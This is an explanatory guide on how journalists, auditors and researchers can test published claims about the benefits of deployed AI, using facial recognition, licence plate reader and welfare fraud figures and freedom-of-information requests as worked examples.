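# How outsiders can check claims about the benefits of deployed AI when the operator holds the data

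## What a benefit claim is and who holds the evidence for it

Organisations that use AI often publish figures for what it achieves. A police force reports arrests, a welfare agency reports the fraud it has stopped, and a company reports the hours its staff have saved. Budgets, purchases and laws can depend on these figures, but the organisation that runs the system usually holds the only records that could be used to check them. Journalists, auditors, researchers, legislators and buyers can still test the figures, though some methods work only if the organisation cooperates or the law compels it to.

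One such figure comes from Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026). The company sells automatic licence plate readers, which are roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles, with software that lets police search for a plate. It estimated that in 2025 its technology assisted in solving 20% of the cases that police cleared (closed, usually by an arrest) in the places where its customers work. To test that, an outsider would need a list of the cases each force cleared, a log of officers' plate searches with times and case numbers, and enough of each case file to see whether a search produced the suspect or only confirmed what detectives already knew. The forces hold the case files, and both they and the company hold search data. The FBI's public statistics count crimes and clearances but do not record which tools helped.

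A benefit claim is a public statement, which anyone can make, that a deployed AI system achieved something of value, usually expressed as a number. A deployer is the organisation that runs the system in real use, and a vendor is the company that sells or supplies it to the deployer. In this example, the vendor made the claim, but the deployers, which were the police forces, held most of the evidence. A reporter who wants the case files therefore needs to ask the police forces.

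### Four kinds of claim

*AI in the public sector*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, sorts the usual promises into greater efficiency, which saves time or money, and better quality. Dividing claims by their unit helps with checking them, because each unit requires different records. Quality has no unit of its own, so figures for it are generally accuracy rates or counts.

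The most familiar benefit claims are counts of activity, such as arrests after a live facial recognition match, stolen cars recovered or missing people found. To check a count, an outsider needs a list of the events and a rule that ties each event to the system. Sometimes no list exists. Flock Safety projected its figure of more than 10,000 missing people located in a year from the agencies that answered a survey sent to all its customers. Two methods of projection gave about 9,900 and 11,900, and when the company repeated the calculation on reshuffled samples of agencies, the results ranged from 8,000 to 19,600.

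Accuracy claims are about how often a system's outputs are right. Many systems in public use produce alerts, each of which flags a person, sound, payment or claim for human attention. Someone has to find out whether each alert was right, and also check a sample of the cases the system did not flag to find the ones it missed.

A money claim is normally a count multiplied by a price, so it has the weaknesses of both. The amount an agency saves by stopping a wrong payment depends on how long the payment would have continued, which nobody observes. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports an Ada Lovelace Institute briefing's finding that many savings estimates do not properly account for the lifetime cost of the AI.

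Claims about time saved, such as minutes per document, depend on which steps are timed. Global Government Forum's *Measuring up* reports that the institute's researchers found large differences in how long professionals who use AI to transcribe meetings spent checking the transcripts. A figure that counts the time saved on typing but not the time spent checking will be too high, by an amount that varies from one worker to the next.

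### What a deployer decides when it controls the data

The most basic decision is what to record. The criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, writing in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market American think tank, described a Missouri city's log of plate searches, obtained through a records request. Officers had explained 85% of the searches with a single word, and fewer than 3% were linked to a criminal case. That does not prove that the searches were useless or improper, since an officer may have had a case in mind and not typed the number. But nobody inside or outside the force could work out from that log what share of the city's solved cases the cameras had helped with.

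A deployer also decides how to define an outcome. Words such as "assisted" and "involved" can cover anything from the decisive lead to a routine search that added nothing, and the denominator (the total of which the figure is a share) matters as much. Vendors have the same freedom in their own publications. Flock Safety published *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* in 2024, and two years later its figure was 20% of cleared cases. The percentage doubled, but the claim probably shrank. By the company's own account most reported crimes go unsolved, so a fifth of the solved ones is less than a tenth of the reported ones, and the newer figure covers only places with Flock customers. The company also counts about a million investigations "supported" in 2025, which includes searches and help to neighbouring forces that need not have solved anything. In a footnote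 it describes its figures as "directional estimates rather than audited totals".

An operator's choice of which periods and sites to publish can also distort a benefit claim. Mourtgos and Adams studied 216 police agencies that had installed fixed plate readers, and found that clearances of vehicle thefts rose by about 16%. The rise began some months before the recorded start date, because departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft. A force that compared the year before that push with the year after installation would credit the cameras with the whole rise. Site selection can mislead in a similar way. Flock Safety's cameras watch roads in more than 6,000 American communities, and nearly 700 agencies answered its survey. The company checked that the sample resembled its customer base in the size of the populations served, but that check could not show whether satisfied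 customers were more likely to reply.

Whoever holds the data decides who may see it. Mourtgos and Adams could do their study because they knew the month in which each of 216 agencies switched on its first camera. They combined those dates with FBI crime data and compared the agencies with about 1,800 others. The dates came from the vendor, Flock Safety, which states in *Independent Study* (2026) that it supplied the deployment data and answered product questions but neither paid for the research nor shaped it. The results were mixed for the company. Vehicle theft fell by about 11% relative to the comparison agencies, but the cameras did not detectably speed up the return of stolen vehicles overall. Even so, a vendor that expected a bad result could have declined to share its data, and the public would not have known that a study was missing.

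Governments face some pressure to open their data. In *Transparency and a refreshed Code of Practice for Statistics*, Young (2025) told British ministers that openness about the figures behind government communications should be the default. Young was writing as deputy chair of the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics. Such openness is not yet universal, and the Authority's listed cases include a Prime Minister's party conference claim, not about AI, that rested on unpublished data. In such cases the regulator advises departments and sometimes writes publicly.

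### Why a wrong figure need not be a lie

An organisation that publishes a doubtful figure for the benefits of an AI system often has no accurate one to withhold. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, noted that few such evaluations had yet taken place, and advised evaluators to collect a baseline, meaning information about the situation before the system arrives. This is difficult for AI because some systems make possible an activity that did not exist before, others take over work that is complex or a matter of judgement, and many change quickly while in use. If a department did not record how long its staff took to summarise a file in 2023, any later figure for hours saved must rely on memory. The Netherlands Court of Audit similarly found that for 35% of the AI systems in use at the government organisations it examined,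 nobody knew whether they met expectations.

Flock Safety's 20% figure has the same problem. Agencies that formally tracked the technology's contribution gave the company counts, and those that did not gave percentage estimates. The company started its calculation from 307 of these estimates and matched each to the agency's crime and clearance numbers in FBI data, so that larger departments counted for more. This weighting sensibly corrects for size, but it cannot correct an estimate that was wrong when the agency made it. If officers tend to remember the cases where a camera helped, the estimates will tend to be too high in every agency.

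The 2024 study had this problem too. Flock Safety employees conducted it, and two academics oversaw it. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later told 404 Media for *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* that he would have done things much differently. He had changed the direction of his own research on the company because police departments' information was "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistical analysis. The company published an answer even though the departments had not kept the records needed to reach one, but this could have happened without anyone being dishonest.

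### Who gains from a high figure

Vendors can use benefit claims to sell their products. Flock Safety, for example, regularly publishes in-house studies and uses them in its marketing, 404 Media reported. Mourtgos and Adams argue that vendors who depend on subscriptions also have reason not to embarrass the departments that pay for them, so a vendor's audit of its customers is a weak safeguard.

Agencies have already paid for the products they assess. A police chief who answers a vendor's survey is rating a purchase that the force may have to defend to a city council. In British central government, HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the official guide to evaluation, tells departments that they need evidence of effectiveness for spending reviews and when auditors and parliamentary committees ask for it. This requirement is meant to ensure accountability, and a department that evaluates honestly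 will meet it. But it also means that the department holding the data needs a good result by a known date.

Ministers are drawn to large early estimates. In May 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered a question about AI and efficiency by citing up to £45 billion a year in potential gains from digital government, up to £36 billion of it from simplifying and automating delivery (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2026). This is a forecast, so it is not a benefit claim. A year earlier, when asked why the government's Spending Review left out the £45 billion, Darren Jones, then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, replied that it represented a long-term estimate of potential benefits (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). Such estimates can still influence spending. According to Markson, the Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing warned that a single productivity estimate can contribute to decisions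 to spend billions, and it criticised selective use of positive findings and industry influence on research.

An incentive to overstate a benefit is a reason to check the figure, but it isn't evidence that the figure is false. A vendor with a good product also has an incentive to let outsiders check, because their confirmation helps it more than its own marketing does. That may be why Flock Safety shared its installation dates.

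### Precision, base rate and counterfactual

Three ideas recur in almost every check, and an invented example can introduce them. Suppose a council makes 10,000 housing payments a month, of which 200 are wrong. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are the kind the system looks for, is 2%. The council buys a system that flags 500 payments a month. Staff check all 500 and find that 100 are wrong, so the system's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is 20%.

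Whether 20% is good depends on the base rate. Staff who picked 500 payments at random would expect to find 10 errors, so a flagged payment is ten times as likely to be wrong as a randomly chosen one. This ratio is called the lift. The council could also describe the same system as "95% accurate", since it was right about the 100 errors it caught and the 9,400 sound payments it left alone. But a system that never flagged anything would be right about 9,800 payments, which makes it 98% accurate.

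Before the council bought the system, the same staff chose 500 payments a month to check, based on tip-offs and experience, and found 70 errors. The counterfactual is what would have happened over the same period without the system. If the staff would have carried on as before, it is 70 errors a month, so the system added 30 of the 100 now found. At £300 an error, the council might announce savings of £30,000 a month, but only £9,000 of that comes from the system. If the licence costs £10,000 a month, the council is losing money on it.

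In practice, the outsider seldom has all these numbers. The council cannot know that 200 payments are wrong unless somebody also checks payments that the system did not flag, and it cannot know about the 70 unless somebody kept the old results. Nor can anyone observe a counterfactual directly. HM Treasury recommends estimating it from a control group that did not receive the intervention and is either effectively identical to the group that did or different from it in known ways. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* rates simple before-and-after comparisons as weak, because other things may have changed in between.

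The plate reader figures show that a camera assisted in a fifth of solved cases, but not how many of those cases police would have solved without it. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) reviewed FBI data and found that the city's surveillance network had not brought a matching rise in the police department's clearance rates. Both findings can be true if officers used the cameras in cases they would have cleared anyway, or if the cameras helped while something else, such as a loss of detectives, pulled the rate down. The clearance rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

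### The order of work

An outsider can't know which records to ask for until they have established what the number in a claim counts, over which period and out of what total. If the deployer is a public body, they can then request the records under freedom-of-information law. If a request fails or the law does not apply, they can turn to auditors, regulators and courts. If the records stay closed or never existed, outsiders can sometimes measure the result independently, as the Atlanta reporters tried to do with FBI data. Outsiders who do get records need to check them for gaps and errors before calculating from them, and it is worth asking how much of the result the system itself caused only after that check.

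Claims about fraud caught and time saved each need further tests. Claims by the developers of the most advanced AI models are the hardest to check, because one company may build the system, run it, hold the logs and publish the figures.

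## Restating the claim so that it can be tested

A claim can be tested once it has a numerator (what the deployer counted), a denominator, a period, a definition of success and a comparison, but a headline figure seldom includes all of these. Live facial recognition in policing is a good example because several forces publish enough for an outsider to fill in most of the gaps. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. When a face is similar enough to a watchlist photograph, the software alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

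Police in Western Australia trialled live facial recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026. According to Western Australia Police's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the system scanned 1,380,882 faces over 100 deployments and produced 292 alerts, nine of which were wrong, and officers made 122 arrests. The force put its rate of incorrect alerts at 0.00065%.

### Nine errors out of what?

The force reached 0.00065% by dividing nine wrong alerts by 1,380,882 faces. Dividing the same nine by the 292 alerts gives 3.08%. Both figures are correct. The first is the chance that the system will wrongly flag someone walking past the van, about one in 153,000 on each pass. The second is the chance that an alert an officer is looking at is wrong, about one in 32, which means the system's precision was about 97%.

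A police force that wants to show how rarely the cameras trouble the public has a fair reason to quote the first figure. But that figure will be low almost regardless of how accurate the alerts are, because almost nobody who passes is on the watchlist and so the system produces few alerts. It produced only one for every 4,700 or so faces, so even if all 292 alerts had been wrong, the error rate would have been about 0.02%.

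London's main force, the Metropolitan Police (the Met), uses the same denominator, the number of faces scanned. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) announced 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, and ten false alerts among more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%. The announcement omitted the total number of alerts, which Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, gave as 2,077 from 203 deployments. Ten false alerts out of 2,077 is 0.48%, or one in 208, so the system also did well on this stricter measure. South West Londoner reported from the deployment records that this share fell from 87.5% in 2020, when the Met used the cameras only three times, to 0.56% in 2025.

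A trial that went badly shows the weakness of the per-face rate most clearly. British Transport Police, the force for Britain's railways, used the same technology in London stations from February to July 2026. *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026) reported that the cameras scanned more than half a million faces and produced a single alert, which was wrong.

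| Force and period | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, as share of faces | Wrong, as share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia Police, June–October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.08% |
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024–September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| British Transport Police, February–July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

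By the measure the police forces prefer, the system that never found anybody was the most accurate of the three.

Neither denominator includes the people on the watchlist who walked past unnoticed. The forces delete every face that triggers no alert, which protects the public's privacy but leaves no operational record of the misses.

### From alert to conviction

Counting only arrests makes arrest the measure of success and leaves out the other outcomes. In Western Australia, 292 alerts led to 122 arrests, or 42%. Officers also identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders and checked on the welfare of ten people. Together with the nine errors, these outcomes account for 287 alerts. At least five are therefore unexplained, and more if police also counted any of the sex offenders among the arrests. Finding a registered sex offender who is obeying the rules may be useful to the officers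 who supervise him, or it may tell them nothing new. The force did not publish how many of the 146 were in breach.

The Met made 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts, a rate of 46%. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The other 1,115 alerts did not end in an arrest, which partly supports the objection. But only ten alerts were false, so nearly all of those people were on a watchlist. The Met's watchlists include people who must obey court-imposed conditions, and officers may check such a person and find nothing wrong.

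The public record does not show how many people police stop after an alert. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log with a row for every deployment, has columns for arrests, other outcomes and "no action", but none for stops. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Zoë Garbett (2026), a Green Party member of the London Assembly, which scrutinises the Mayor, counted 925 people whom police stopped in 2025 and took no action against, compared with 1,130 arrests. If her 925 comes from the "no action" column, it probably overstates these stops, because officers do not approach everyone the system flags. They did not approach four of the ten people in the Met's false alerts. Nobody can establish the number afterwards because, as the Mayor told Garbett, officers have no duty to record such stops.

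An arrest is followed by a decision on whether to charge. The Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* reported that deployments in Croydon, south London, had led to 249 arrests since the start of 2024, and that 193 of those people (78%) had since been charged or cautioned (given a formal warning). Across London, the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reported more than 2,100 arrests and more than 1,400 charges or cautions, a lower share of about two thirds.

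The remaining third are not necessarily innocent, since some of the arrests were recent and prosecutors may not have decided on them yet. Charges are also a flawed test, because 549 of the Met's 962 arrests were of people wanted by the courts, and someone who has skipped a hearing has usually been charged already. The percentage understates how many of these arrests had a sound basis if the Met counts only new charges, and is a poor measure of what the cameras added if it counts old ones. The Met does not specify in its announcements which it counts.

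Convictions are the last step in the chain, and neither the Met nor the Western Australian force has published a total for them. Conviction figures would show whether the arrests were worth making, which matters, but they would not measure the cameras' accuracy, because a jury can acquit someone who was correctly identified. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, however, argued that if half of the 122 people arrested in Western Australia were not convicted, the true error rate would be 50%, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which summarised a Guardian report. A similar chain applies to fraud alerts, from a flagged payment to a proven overpayment.

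### One arrest every 35 minutes

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police fixed live facial recognition cameras to lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon instead of using a van. *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reported 173 arrests over 24 operations. It also reported a fall in crime in the area, but whether the cameras caused the fall is a separate question.

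The rate of one arrest every 35 minutes is based on how long the cameras were running, not on police time. Multiplying 173 arrests by 35 minutes gives about 101 hours, or a little over four hours for each operation. Half of this can be checked against the force's own log, which lists 12 deployments at North End, Croydon's main shopping street, between January and March 2026. They lasted 50 hours and 39 minutes and led to 89 arrests, or one every 34 minutes, which is close to the claimed rate.

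The log also gives a comparison missing from the headline. Over the same three months, the Met made 62 deployments elsewhere in London, lasting about 319 hours and leading to 269 arrests, or one every 71 minutes. The Met had said in January that its new way of working cut the time to find a wanted person by more than half compared with vans, and these figures are consistent with that. But they can't show that the lamppost cameras caused the difference. Those cameras were only in Croydon, which the Met had picked partly because earlier deployments there had gone well.

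The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026) cited the roughly 170 Croydon arrests when the Met set out plans for cameras in central London. The log lists three deployments at Oxford Circus, in the West End, between February and July 2026. They led to ten arrests in nearly 16 and a half hours, or one every 99 minutes.

The larger omission is officers' time. Specialist officers and neighbourhood teams were on the ground throughout every Croydon operation, and the police also had to watch the camera feeds from elsewhere. Each arrest used 350 minutes of officers' time, or nearly six hours, if ten officers took part, and almost twelve hours if twenty did. Neither figure includes planning the operation or taking the suspect into custody. The true number of officers is unknown. Garbett asked how many had been deployed in total since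 the operations began, on average, and on one date. The Met replied that it could not give exact figures because of the "dynamic nature" of the operations. The Mayor told her that nobody recorded the hours or the specific costs, because the cameras support wider police work.

That answer has some merit, because some of the officers would have been patrolling a crime hotspot anyway, and it would be unfair to attribute all of their time to the cameras. But the Met has also claimed that facial recognition saves officer time and money, which it cannot know without counting the hours. A proper test would compare the officer hours per arrest with facial recognition to the hours detectives spend finding similar people by ordinary means, such as knocking on doors.

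British Transport Police did give a cost for its trial. Equipment hire and police staffing came to £320,786, according to Carter, or about £17,800 for each of the 18 deployments. A claim about cost also depends on the period it covers. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* reported that police in Wales had spent more than £3.5 million on facial recognition since 2017, for 93 arrests, or roughly £38,000 an arrest. But South Wales Police spent £1.1 million of that in the first year and only about £188,000 in 2024, so an account that began later would show much lower spending.

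### The trial that caught nobody

British Transport Police trialled facial recognition cameras to identify and catch people wanted for serious offences. By June 2026 the cameras had scanned more than 330,000 faces without a correct alert, and Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) called the figures "laughable". The trial ended the next month with no arrests, and the force then extended it for four months and took it into London Underground stations.

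Bad luck is unlikely to explain the empty result. In Western Australia the system made one correct alert for about every 4,900 faces, and in London about one for every 1,450. At those rates, half a million faces should have produced between about 100 and 350 correct alerts. Something about the stations was different, perhaps the passengers, the watchlist or the position of the cameras. The force promised a full assessment when the pilot ended, and the first thing to look for in it is the reason for the empty result. Fraser Sampson, a former UK commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, said: "Success for the police trying to catch people means people being caught."

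If the force had not disclosed its results, another railway force deciding whether to buy the system would have had only the street results to go on. It would not have known that a tool that works on London's shopping streets found nobody on the city's station concourses. The effect on the average would have mattered less, since adding the 18 fruitless deployments to the Met's 203 lowers it only from 4.7 arrests per deployment to 4.4.

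Several British bodies publish records of deployments that produced no alerts or no arrests. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) includes days with no alerts, such as one in Bolton when the cameras scanned 3,204 faces. The UK government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) lists a three-day operation covering ten sailings at the port of Holyhead that also produced no alerts. In the Metropolitan Police log, six of the 74 deployments in the first quarter of 2026 led to no arrests. The Met's announcements tend to give running totals, which hide this kind of detail. A running total can only grow, and the Met's grew as deployments rose from 180 in 2024 to 231 in 2025. Arrests per deployment were 4.9 in 2025 and 4.8 in early 2026, so recent growth has come from using the cameras more often.

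### What the forces and their critics make of the figures

The Met argues that these are real arrests of people who might otherwise have stayed at large. Between September 2024 and September 2025, more than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls, and one man arrested at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival had been wanted by the courts for nearly ten years. The force also says that it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert, and that officers spoke to each of the six people they stopped in error that year for less than five minutes. Western Australia's police commissioner, Col Blanch, likewise said that the nine errors there led to no arrests or complaints.

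Critics reply that the typical arrest is less dramatic than the examples. Garbett found that the Met's annual report lists theft and related offences as the largest group of arrests, followed by breaches of orders, and lists no arrests for terrorism. Officers told her that the watchlists contained no missing people. She also objects that the Met never made a business case for the technology. She wants the force to stop using it immediately, so she is not neutral, but her evidence comes mostly from the Met's own documents and the Mayor's written answers, which anyone can look up.

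The choice of period affects whether the claim about short stops is true. In February 2024 police stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to protect young people from knife crime, after a false alert near London Bridge. They held him for about 30 minutes. This happened seven months before the Met's reporting year began, so the five-minute claim is true of that year but would have been false of the year before.

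Eight of the ten people in that year's false alerts were Black. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the Met said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the racial make-up of the crowds. If half of the people who walked past were Black, and the errors were independent of one another, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 times. If a quarter were Black, it would do so about once in 2,400 times. The force deletes the faces of people who trigger no alert, so it can only estimate the make-up of the crowds.

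The evidence published so far supports the Met's claim that its alerts nearly always identify the right person, whichever denominator is used. No figures yet support its claim to save time and money. The critics are right to ask for officer hours and costs, but their argument is weaker when they treat every alert without an arrest as a failure.

### Questions to ask of any benefit claim

- What does the number count, and who decides whether a case belongs in it?
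- Out of what total? Try at least one other denominator and see whether the claim still impresses.
- How bad could this measure have looked? If every alert had been wrong, would the headline have shown it?
- What period does the figure cover, and what happened just before it started?
- Which sites, trials or customers does it leave out, and did any of them get nothing?
- How many cases got as far as the next stage (from alert to stop, from arrest to charge, from flagged payment to money recovered)?
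- Do the parts add up to the total? If they don't, which cases are missing or counted twice?
- What did the system miss, and did anyone look?
- How many hours of staff time went in, and how much money, including the set-up costs?
- Compared with what? The answer might be another place, an earlier year or the old way of doing the job.
- Who holds the record that would answer each of these, and does that record exist?

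## Getting records through freedom-of-information requests

Freedom-of-information law gives anyone the right to ask a public body for its records, and the body must either supply them or give a legal reason for refusing. For someone with no official position, this is often the only way to get the counts behind a claimed benefit. Requests are useful for checking claims by police forces, councils and government departments, which are covered by the law and hold many of the records.

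### How a request works in the United Kingdom

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers more than 48,000 public authorities, according to evidence given at a House of Commons Procedure Committee hearing (*Written Parliamentary Questions*, 2026). Scotland has its own act and commissioner. A requester writes to the authority describing the information wanted, and need not give a reason. The authority has 20 working days to reply, but can take longer if it has to weigh the public interest in disclosure.

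An authority may refuse a request if the information would take too long to find. The limit is 24 hours of staff time (£600 at £25 an hour) for central government and 18 hours (£450) for most other bodies, according to mySociety (2026), a charity that runs the request website WhatDoTheyKnow. Time spent locating and retrieving the information counts towards the limit, but time spent blacking out parts of it does not. An authority can also add together similar requests that connected people make within 60 working days, so splitting a large request into several small ones may not help.

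Press reports in March 2026 suggested that officials were considering a lower limit. A minister said that Parliament would scrutinise any change (Parallel Parliament, *Freedom of Information*, 2026), although mySociety points out that the government could make it by regulations that need no vote. Miller reported in October that the old limits still stood (*Freedom of Information in the news*, 2026).

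A requester who is refused can ask the authority for an internal review of its decision. *What to do if you are dissatisfied with the response*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), offers wording for the letter asking for a review and recommends that authorities finish the review within 20 working days. In central government, between 20% and 30% of reviews change the decision. The next step is a free complaint to the regulator. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as DCMS, the culture department, announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO upheld about 55% of complaints at least in part. A requester who loses there can appeal, also for free, to the First-tier Tribunal, which looks at the whole case again. Higher courts hear appeals on points of law only.

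These odds make it worth persisting, but the process is slow. Warren Seddon, the ICO's director for freedom of information, told the committee in May 2026 that complaints had risen from 7,639 to 10,713 in a year and that most new cases waited eight months before anyone took them up. He expected the wait to reach 16 months by the end of the financial year. By the time the ICO takes up a complaint, a minister may have been quoting the disputed figure for two years.

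### How a request works in the United States

The US Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies. An agency has 20 working days to respond, plus ten more in unusual circumstances. A requester who disagrees with the outcome has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, and can then sue in federal court. Unlike the British act, it has no cost ceiling. Agencies can charge for searches, though journalists and academic researchers generally pay only for copies.

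The federal Freedom of Information Act does not cover city and state police. Each state has its own public-records law, so a reporter who wants records of a city's gunshot alerts has to use that state's procedure. Illinois gives public bodies five business days to answer most requests, and a requester can ask the state Attorney General's office to review a refusal. In New York, a requester who is refused appeals within the agency first and can then go to court.

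### The grounds for refusal that matter most

The law enforcement exemption comes up most often with fraud and policing systems. Section 31 of the UK act covers information whose disclosure "would, or would be likely to, prejudice" the prevention of crime, the prosecution of offenders or the collection of tax, among other things. The authority must still release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. The US federal act has a similar exemption for investigative techniques where disclosure could help people get round the law.

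Section 43 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and information that could damage somebody's commercial interests, subject to a public interest test. The US federal equivalent protects confidential business information that a company has given to an agency. A vendor's source code plainly falls within these exemptions, but the case for withholding a performance target in a public contract is much weaker because the public paid for the performance. Authorities that cite several exemptions have had an advantage since July 2025, when the UK Supreme Court ruled that the public interest factors under each can be weighed together, as the ICO's *The public interest test* notes.

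About a quarter of central government refusals are based on cost. The public interest in the records doesn't affect these refusals, but a narrower request can bring the cost down, and the authority is supposed to help the requester find one.

The last common reply is that the authority does not hold the information. The law covers only existing records, so an authority does not have to write an explanation or carry out new research. This reply can be useful to someone checking a benefit claim. If a council has announced that its AI saved 4,000 hours and then replies that it has no record of how it calculated the number, the requester has learned that nobody can verify the claim.

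### Fifty-one requests to one department

How much requesters obtain in practice depends heavily on the authority. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, studied requests to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits and uses data matching and machine learning to look for fraud and error. They searched WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes requests and replies, for terms such as "fraud dwp algorithm". They found 51 requests, made between April 2018 and December 2024, and collected 44 documents that the department had released in response.

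| Period in which people made the requests | Requests | Answered in full | Answered in part | Refused | Not held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018–May 2022 | 21 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| July 2022–February 2023 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| July 2023–December 2024 | 18 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 51 | 7 | 24 | 16 | 4 |

The department answered 14% of the requests in full. Central government bodies fully granted 37% of the requests they could resolve in early 2026, according to *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). The gap is wide, though the two figures cover different years and sort replies differently. The department's full answers were also of little use for checking claims about AI's benefits. They covered matters such as the purpose of a data-matching service, the date a model went live and the department's guide to automated decisions. The department refused a December 2024 request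 for its algorithm's error rate.

Persistence made a large difference. In four cases the department released documents only after the requester complained to the ICO. It first refused one of these requests on grounds of cost, then released eight documents, all heavily redacted. Others who asked for the same papers and accepted the first refusal got nothing. The department also refused two requests for its analysis of whether a model treated groups of claimants fairly, then gave it to a third requester in August 2024.

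Requests for named documents worked better than general questions, at least at first. Four requests for specific papers between July 2019 and August 2021 produced lightly redacted copies, while the department tended to refuse broad questions about how it used AI. From 2020 it cited section 31 more often, including against requests that named the document.

Currie and Spring combined these partial answers. Officials sometimes refuse a harmless-looking request because of the "mosaic effect", the risk that someone could combine the answer with other public information and cause harm. The researchers called their own approach a "good faith mosaic". They numbered the requests in date order and read every reply alongside the annual reports, audit reports and parliamentary answers that had prompted it. The method also works on a single document released more than once. The department gave three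 requesters the same data protection impact assessment, a form that identifies a project's privacy risks, and the third copy had far fewer redactions than the earlier ones.

The combined replies give a fair amount of detail about the Advances Model, which scores requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. An advance is a loan that new claimants can ask for while they wait for their first payment. The department's own staff built the model and trained it on past requests. Requests with high scores go to a caseworker, who may ask for more information. Caseworkers also receive a random sample of lower-scoring requests, and do not know which are which. So the department has a random control group, checked in the same way as the flagged requests, and must hold the results for both.

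Currie and Spring looked at one department and one website, so they missed requests that journalists and charities sent directly. But their finding about persistence fits the national figures on reviews and complaints, and it probably applies to other authorities.

### What the department published, and the 17 fields it withheld

British departments are also supposed to publish some information without waiting for a request. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body fills in a form about each algorithmic tool it uses, and the government publishes the form online. Ministers introduced the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory across government in 2024, but through guidance rather than legislation. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 125 records, all but nine from 2025 or later.

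The form for DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* appeared in December 2025. In 17 fields the department wrote only that it had withheld the answer under section 31. Most of these concern data, including how much the model uses and how staff clean, store and share it. The department also withheld the model's name, which is the title of the page, and its architecture, although the form elsewhere describes the model as a supervised binary classifier, a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones into two groups. It is hard to see what harm the department avoided by withholding either.

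The most serious loss is the field for frequency and scale of use, which could show how many requests the model flags. The form does include the claim that the model is "around 3 times more effective" at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. This figure is a lift, the ratio of two detection rates, and neither rate can be worked out from it alone. If caseworkers found fraud in 1% of the random sample, the model's precision was about 3%, meaning they found no fraud in about 97 of every 100 flagged requests. If they found it in 10% of the sample, its precision was about 30%.

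The department's most senior official told MPs that staff had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, saving less than £5 million, as Trendall reported. Dividing 7,000 by the number of requests the model flagged would give its precision, but the department has withheld that number.

Nobody can appeal against a blank field in a transparency record. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that departments therefore risk "marking their own homework" when they use the exemption. Readers can instead ask for the contents of the 17 fields in a freedom-of-information request, which would give them the usual right to a review and a complaint if the department refused.

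### The gaming argument

Departments defend this secrecy by arguing that disclosure would help people evade the system. According to Trendall, the DWP says the missing details could be useful to people who want to defraud it. The regulator accepts the general reasoning, and ICO's *Criminal and civil law* advises that people are more likely to commit a crime if they believe they can avoid being caught.

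Some information is dangerous in this way. A fraudster who learned that the model gives extra weight to claims with a newly opened bank account would use an older one. ICO's *How should we apply the public interest test* describes a comparable case. A tribunal ordered Camden council in London to disclose a list of empty properties, even though it agreed that organised squatters would use the list. The Upper Tribunal overturned the order in 2012 because the lower tribunal had taken too narrow a view of the harm that crime causes.

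Checking a benefit claim does not require information that would help people game the system. A monthly count of flagged requests and confirmed frauds would not show a fraudster what to change on the form. The department could reasonably object that a very low count would encourage people to attempt fraud. But it has already disclosed that the model leads to about 2,300 rejections a year, equal to less than 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances paid in 2024/25, so publishing the number of flags would probably not encourage anyone further.

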